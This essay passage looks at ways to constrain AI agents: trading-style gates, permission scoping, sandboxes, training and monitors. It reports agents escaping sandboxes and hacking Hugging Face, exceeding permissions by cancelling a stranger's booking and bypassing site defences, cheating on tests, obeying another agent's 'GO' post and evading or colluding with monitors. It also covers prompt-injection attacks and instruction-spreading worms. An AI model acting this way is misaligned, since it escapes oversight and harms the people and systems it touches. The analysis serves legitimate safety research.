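Stock trading is a market of that kind, and US regulators responded by requiring a gate. Trading firms reach an exchange through a broker, and before the rule, some brokers let their fastest customers send orders straight to the exchange unchecked. Checks take time, so a broker that insisted on them could lose those customers to one that didn't.

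In 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted Rule 15c3-5, known as the market access rule. Every broker with access to an exchange must have automatic controls that stop certain orders before they reach the market:

- orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, over a credit or capital limit set in advance
- orders with a price or size that looks like a mistake, judged one at a time or over a short period
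- orders that appear to be duplicates

The broker must control these checks itself, not leave them to the customer. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply. The limits cover running totals, like the refund shop's daily cap, as well as single orders. Because every broker has to run the checks, none can lawfully win customers by dropping them.

The rule was already in force on 1 August 2012, when Knight Capital, one of the largest traders of US shares, began trading with faulty order-routing software. In about 45 minutes the software sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and the firm lost over $460 million. Branwen finds the episode unsurprising, because a high-speed trading firm cannot have many people approving its decisions and stay profitable, and the few it has may not work out what is wrong before losses mount.

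A deterministic gate can stop an action without anyone having to work out what is wrong. The SEC concluded in 2013 that Knight had lacked adequate controls at the last point before it sent orders to the market, and Knight paid a $12 million penalty. The firm had set capital limits but had not connected them to anything that could automatically stop the orders, so in Anderson's terms, the mechanism didn't always run.

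Knight bore the trading loss itself, so it already had a strong financial reason to install a working gate, and shifting more of the cost onto the firm would have added little incentive. The case suggests that a legal requirement can stop firms from competing by removing gates, but that someone still has to test whether the gates work.

Limits are unusually easy to impose on trading because price, size and capital are numbers, every order has to pass through a broker, and one regulator oversees the brokers. A bank could similarly check an agent's payments. But no one is in a position to check all the emails an agent sends or the code it changes, and few of the harms these can cause can be reduced to a number.

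### What guidance and law ask of agent permissions

Most official work on agent permissions is advisory. Anthropic refers companies to guidance from six government agencies on adopting AI agents. Australia's cyber security centre led the work, and the US cyber-defence agency CISA and Britain's NCSC took part. Anthropic also recommends ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. Following these documents is voluntary, so a careful firm can't rely on its rivals to follow them.

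Another project, at the US standards agency NIST, concerns the identity and authorisation of agents. The issue is whether an agent should have its own identity and permissions or inherit its user's. Inheriting them is simple, but the agent then gets all the user's access, including any the user has forgotten about. It also gains more whenever the user does, without anyone deciding that it should. Cowork avoids part of this problem by giving each session its own token, which carries fewer rights than the user's credentials and can be revoked separately. Anthropic thinks the eventual answer may combine the two approaches.

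The European Union's AI Act, a binding law adopted in 2024, requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to design them so that people can oversee and stop them. The oversight must suit the system's risks and autonomy, and the people responsible must be able to stay aware of automation bias. But these provisions don't prescribe a gate or list what an agent may access, and an ordinary coding agent usually falls outside the high-risk category.

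Industry guidance from the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI, 2026) describes an Australian case from August. A consumer's agent, built on Claude, was booking a gym class when it found that the booking system didn't check who was cancelling a reservation. The agent cancelled a stranger's place, though nobody had asked it to. A sandbox wouldn't have prevented this, because the agent had permission to use the booking system.

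CoSAI therefore recommends that each permission specify on whose behalf the agent acts, what it may do, what it may act on, and under which conditions. The gym agent's permission would then have read "cancel this member's own bookings" instead of "use the booking system". A gate outside the agent's reach should check every action against these terms.

When one agent delegates work to another, the second should receive the same authority or less:

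authority of the second agent ⊆ authority of the first

An agent that may refund up to $100 on any order could let a helper refund up to $20 on order 4417, but could not let it refund $200. If the receiving system can't express the narrower permission, it should refuse the request. These rules prevent permissions from widening as work passes down a chain, but they don't limit the total amount refunded. An agent with a $100 limit could give ten helpers limits of $100 each, and together they could pay out $1,000 unless the gate counts all their refunds against one cap.

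## Should effort go into stronger barriers, better-behaved models or less general agents?

Ten helpers that share one $100 refund cap are safe only if they can't get around the gate that counts their refunds, and they are less likely to get around it if they aren't trying to. After the Hugging Face incident, people disagreed about whether the barriers or the models needed more work. Many security engineers wanted AI companies to build proper barriers, while many people who worry about AI safety wanted them to stop training models that look for a way out. Others had been arguing since early 2025 that developers shouldn't build such general agents at all.

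### Barriers first

Anthropic recommends containing an agent through its environment first and steering the model's behaviour second. Training, filters and human approval each miss some bad actions, and a fixed boundary remains in place when all three fail.

Bhattarai and Vu add that training can't supply the information a model would need. Whether an agent may send a file depends on who is asking and what the company allows, and the model can't reliably tell either from the text of a request. Even a helpful model with perfect intentions would follow a well-disguised instruction from a stranger.

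In *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, the security engineer Marius Horatau (2026) applies this thinking to the events of July. He argues that most of what OpenAI reported as its agents' capabilities came from the agents and a badly built environment together. One example is the shared login that made the message board possible. Another is OpenAI's cleanup after the first break-in, which left secret keys where any agent could read them. On 19 July a different model used those keys to gain administrator access again. Browser makers put more barriers and monitoring behind their sandbox because they assume someone will eventually break it, an assumption Horatau thinks OpenAI never made.

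Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher whom Willison quotes, goes further. He believes an open-weight model from 2025 with suitable tools could have escaped in the same way and broken into most networks. This is a guess, and it is hard to reconcile with the several previously unknown flaws that OpenAI's agents found, but anyone with such a model and a copy of the set-up could test it.

New evidence also counts against relying on a model to approve actions. The security researcher Johann Rehberger reported an attack that got Claude Code to run harmful code about 80% of the time with auto mode on. In a few runs, Claude detected the problem and issued a command to stop the harmful program, but auto mode blocked the command. This was only one attack on one product, but Willison agrees with Rehberger that unattended agents should run in a sandbox with restricted network access and no credentials.

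The hardest objection to stronger barriers is that a useful agent needs a steady supply of information. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, compares a sandbox to a prison with unbreakable walls and an open front gate, where visitors and parcels pass through all day. Green explains that the walls still force all the traffic through that gate, but someone then has to inspect it.

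Barriers are also hard to maintain in a research lab. Green quotes an engineer on OpenAI's agent security team, who says that a training environment may need hundreds of tools and that thousands of researchers keep changing these environments. Any change can break an assumption that the security depends on. An agent that is completely sealed off can also easily tell that it is in a test, which makes its behaviour there less informative.

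Those who favour barriers can reply that a barrier doesn't have to stop every escape if someone can limit the damage and end the escape. The newsletter Hyperdimensional points out that OpenAI's agents reached the internet but never copied themselves elsewhere. Their weights, the numbers that make up a model, stayed on OpenAI's computers, so someone could have found and switched off those computers as a last resort. However, someone would have had to notice the escape first, which took eleven days in July.

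No one outside OpenAI has confirmed that the known remedies work there. Alderson notes that the terms of METR's investigation excluded whether OpenAI's safeguards and repairs were effective. Horatau convincingly explains what went wrong, but doesn't establish that a well-built environment would have prevented it.

### Better-behaved models first

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, wants OpenAI to keep repairing its sandboxes but doesn't expect the repairs to be enough. In *OpenAI Model Hacks Into HuggingFace During Cybersecurity Evaluation* (2026), he argues that the real failure was in training. The day before OpenAI revealed the Hugging Face attack, it had disclosed that an internal model kept trying to break out of its sandboxes and often succeeded. OpenAI took that model offline and added monitoring and training, but Mowshowitz thought these measures didn't fix the cause.

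His follow-up, *More On An Internal OpenAI Model Hacking Into HuggingFace* (2026), argues more generally that no sandbox will hold a sufficiently advanced and motivated AI while still letting it do its job, because each repair closes one route and the AI will find another.

Horatau's list of basic mistakes also supports Mowshowitz's side of the argument. Horatau treats them as mistakes a competent team would avoid. Mowshowitz replies that people make such mistakes all the time, so a safety plan that fails whenever someone does something stupid isn't workable. The incidents of 2026 favour Mowshowitz here, since several organisations with strong reasons to be careful left gaps in their security.

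He also cites AISI tests in which Claude Mythos Preview tried to cheat 7.8% of the time and GPT-5.6 Sol 12.6%. In at least half of its attempts, Sol noticed that it was breaking a constraint and carried on.

Similar behaviour occurs in ordinary use. The journalist Kelsey Piper, whom Mowshowitz quotes, asked Sol which comics in an online archive would be suitable and funny for children. Sol got around the site's defences against automated visitors, copied the archive and sorted 7,000 comics. A sandbox wouldn't have prevented this, because an agent needs permission to visit the site to answer the question.

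On this view, a model's attempt at an attack matters more than whether it succeeds. Mowshowitz, in *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things* (2026), therefore counts Anthropic's incidents as alignment failures, even though someone had left the connection open by mistake. He argues that Claude should have recognised that the targets were real and alerted Anthropic.

Mowshowitz acknowledges that nobody knows how to train this behaviour out reliably. He argues that a company whose models regularly break out should shut them down, and that governments should prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case one proves necessary. His position is consistent, but it depends on companies and governments agreeing to wait.

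A more modest reply is that training already makes a measurable difference to how models behave. In Anthropic's incidents, the newer research model stopped once it recognised that its target was real, and Claude Opus 4.7 didn't. Two models are too few to establish a trend, and making such behaviour rarer doesn't rule it out. But a company that can't build a perfect barrier still benefits if fewer agents try to get past it.

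### Obedient agents that never escape

Green partly agrees with each camp. He thinks the labs haven't yet tried containment properly, and he partly blames how OpenAI is organised. Its security chief is responsible for the products, but the escapes happened in research. Green found no sign of a security team there with clear authority to overrule the researchers or stop a run.

But he also thinks that good containment raises the alignment problem again. Agents produce far too much data for people to read, so another model has to monitor them. That model must be trustworthy and at least somewhat close in ability to the agent it watches. If developers can't build models they trust, they can't build the monitor either. METR ran into a version of this problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to review the agents' transcripts and found that Sol often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was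 reviewing. A deterministic gate doesn't require a trusted model, but it can check traffic only against rules that someone has managed to write.

Green worries most about an agent that stays in its sandbox but obeys the wrong person. During the July incident, one agent decided that attacking Hugging Face was clearly unethical, but changed course when another agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. The agents ran in separate sandboxes, yet they could change one another's behaviour by leaving text in a shared place.

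If that text also tells each agent to pass it on, it becomes a worm, a program that spreads by copying itself from computer to computer. Green expects personal assistants to give worms a way to spread, because they read and write email, chat messages and shared documents for different owners. OpenAI's researchers have published evidence that models will pass on such instructions, though Green knew of no case outside a laboratory.

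A simple model borrowed from the study of epidemics helps to judge how serious this is. Suppose n other agents read what an affected agent writes, and each has a probability p of obeying the instruction and passing it on. On average, each affected agent then affects:

R = n × p

The worm dies out if R is below 1 and spreads if R is above 1. With 30 readers and a 2% chance that each obeys, R is 0.6. With 100 readers, R is 2, and the number of newly affected agents grows about a thousandfold in ten rounds (2¹⁰ = 1,024), as long as there are enough agents left to reach.

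If agents obeyed as rarely as Claude Opus 4.7 did on a single attempt (0.1%), a worm would need more than 1,000 readers per agent to keep spreading. At Kimi K2.5's rate on AgentDyn (11.7%), nine would be enough. These rates are only a rough guide, because they come from different tests and neither involved asking agents to pass anything on. They suggest the danger depends heavily on which models people's assistants use.

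Barriers reduce n by limiting which agents can read one another's output, and training reduces p. Neither has to reach zero to stop a worm from spreading widely. In that respect, a worm is easier to manage than password theft, where one success is enough.

### Less general agents

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes that developers build a Scientist AI, which would explain the world without acting in it. One part would produce theories to account for the data, and the other would use them to answer questions. Both would express their uncertainty as probabilities. A chemist could ask how likely a new compound is to damage the liver, and the system would have no goal that could favor one answer over another.

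Bengio and colleagues also suggest using it as a guardrail for agents that other people build anyway. Before an agent acts, the Scientist AI would estimate the risk, and software would block the action if:

P(harm, given the action and what is known) > limit

The comparison is deterministic, but the estimate comes from a trained model, so this isn't strictly a gate. Someone still has to define harm, as in guaranteed safe AI. A limit on each action also lets small risks add up, just as the shop's limit on each refund lets small refunds add up.

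In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues at Hugging Face reached the related conclusion that developers should stop short of full autonomy and keep some human control. They rank systems by how much control people hand over. At the lowest level, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses between branches, then calls tools, then decides whether to keep going. At the top, it writes and runs new code. They argue that the risks to people grow at every level, and that the risks to safety are the most worrying. Coding agents already write and run their own code, so following this advice today would mean keeping limits that many users are removing.

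Systems that only answer questions could do some of the work people want general agents for, such as producing forecasts, explanations and proofs. But other work requires action, such as buying a kettle, or running tests and reacting to the results. If a person has to carry out every step, that person becomes the bottleneck.

The other way to get the work done is to turn the question-answering system into an agent by putting it in a loop. A short program prompts the system for what a skilled assistant would do next, carries out the answer, feeds back the result and repeats. Mowshowitz says he has told people who insist that AI isn't agentic more than a hundred times that people will make it agentic because it works better that way. This is the most serious difficulty for the position, and Drexler's separate services face a version of it.

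Defenders of a Scientist AI can answer that it would be worth building even if it only checked agents and didn't replace them. A checker only has to be accurate and honest, and having no goals might help with both. The 2025 paper proposes such a system but doesn't test one, so it leaves open whether a non-agentic system could keep up with the strongest agents.

The OpenAI model that kept trying to leave its sandbox also disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been open since 1946. If the same persistence produced both results, a model without it may be safer but also worse at research.

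### Three disagreements that evidence could settle

Much of the argument depends on whether attackers with AI will outpace defenders with AI. Hugging Face's engineers recovered records of about 17,600 actions by the agents over 108 hours, or one every 22 seconds. They wrote that a capable person could have exploited the same weaknesses, and that the difference for defenders was the volume of attempts. Mowshowitz expects attackers to keep the advantage even when both sides have equally good AI, because they can concentrate on one target with little warning and many targets won't use the new tools. But Hugging Face's weaknesses were of familiar kinds, so its experience is weak evidence about well-defended targets.

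Mowshowitz has suggested a better test: having an unrestricted model attack a volunteer from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software. Researchers could do the same with a small, hardened sandbox and repair it after each escape. If each round took the model ten times as long as the last, people who put training first should move towards barriers. If the time stayed about the same, people who rely on barriers should lose confidence in them. In the Trail of Bits test, the time rose from about an hour in the first round to many hours in the third. This result slightly favours barriers, but it comes from only three rounds on one computer.

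People also disagree about whether anyone can know what a model intends. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends treating an agent like an employee who might be a threat, and judging the risk by its abilities and access regardless of its intentions. People who prioritize training can't ignore intentions as easily, because they need some way to tell whether the training worked.

A developer could ask a model to try its hardest to break out of a sandbox before using that sandbox for anything else. Mowshowitz favours this test, but he notes that a model that fails to escape may be either unable to do so or hiding the ability. The agents of 2026 wrote down their plans quite openly, but later models may not.

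Developers could test how well a model's intentions can be known by training a set of models, giving some of them a hidden goal, and asking a separate team to find out which. If teams kept succeeding as the models grew stronger, people who trust only barriers would have good reason to put more weight on training. People who put training first should give it less weight if there were a well-documented case of a model planning an escape while its written reasoning looked harmless.

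It is still unclear whether slower or narrower systems can survive in the market. Repeating Pan and colleagues' 2025 survey with today's models would help answer this. In that survey, most agents ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened. If most still do, even though the models could reliably continue for hundreds of steps, narrow systems can survive without help from the law. If the limits have disappeared wherever models were reliable enough, good products won't be enough, and people who favour less general agents will need regulation.

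### How mixed designs work

Few people in this debate want only one kind of protection. Mowshowitz wants better sandboxes too, Anthropic trains its models as well as containing them, and Bhattarai and Vu call fixed boundaries one essential layer, not a complete solution. They mostly disagree about where the next piece of work would help most. For escapes from a sandbox, a rough calculation is:

escapes = runs × share of runs that attempt one × share of attempts that succeed

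If agents attempt an escape in 1% of a million runs and 1% of those attempts succeed, 100 escape. Cutting either rate tenfold reduces that to 10, so the effort should go wherever a tenfold cut takes less work.

Most companies should probably put their effort into stronger barriers. Many haven't yet restricted their agents' network access or put credentials out of the agents' reach, and the tools for doing so are getting easier to use. In November, Willison and the research lab Prime Radiant released three free sandbox servers with optional allowlists and a way to keep passwords from the agent. At a lab that trains models to find software flaws, each new model tends to succeed in a larger share of its attempts to get past barriers, so reducing the number of attempts matters more.

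Meta's personal assistant, Muse, uses a mixed design. According to Green, the agent runs in a container and can't see the user's credentials. Models outside the container judge whether its actions look safe, and a deterministic component makes the final decision. Green admires the design but still expects a worm to get through eventually, because the hard part, deciding which requests to permit, depends on judgement.

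The layers complement each other because they fail in different situations:

| What goes wrong | Fixed limits | Training | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| A user pastes in a prompt that steals passwords | Stop it if they cover the files or the address | Failed in 24 of 25 tries | May see only an ordinary, authorised call |
| An agent finds an unknown flaw in its sandbox | That layer fails, though another may hold | Makes attempts rarer | Can alert staff if the agent can't tamper with it |
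| An agent writes a false statement in a report it may write | No effect | May help | Helps if the checker knows the facts |
| Instructions spread from one agent to others | Reduce how many agents they reach | Makes each agent less likely to obey | Can notice the same text in many places |

Fixed rules can also trigger a review by a person or another model. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, criticises OpenAI for assessing its model's intent only once, at the start of the test. He says that a long task can create new risks as the agent gains new capabilities, and that each change should prompt a review of which tools it may use and whether the task should continue (Ramesh, 2026, *When the sandbox won't hold*). Software can reliably detect when an agent obtains a new login or reaches a new network, and can pause the run at that point, but a person or another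 model then has to decide what the change means.

When layers are combined, one can weaken another. If developers penalise a model whenever a monitor flags its written reasoning, the model may learn to write harmless-looking reasoning and keep behaving as before. Developers can reduce that risk by keeping at least one monitor out of training and using it only to check the trained model.
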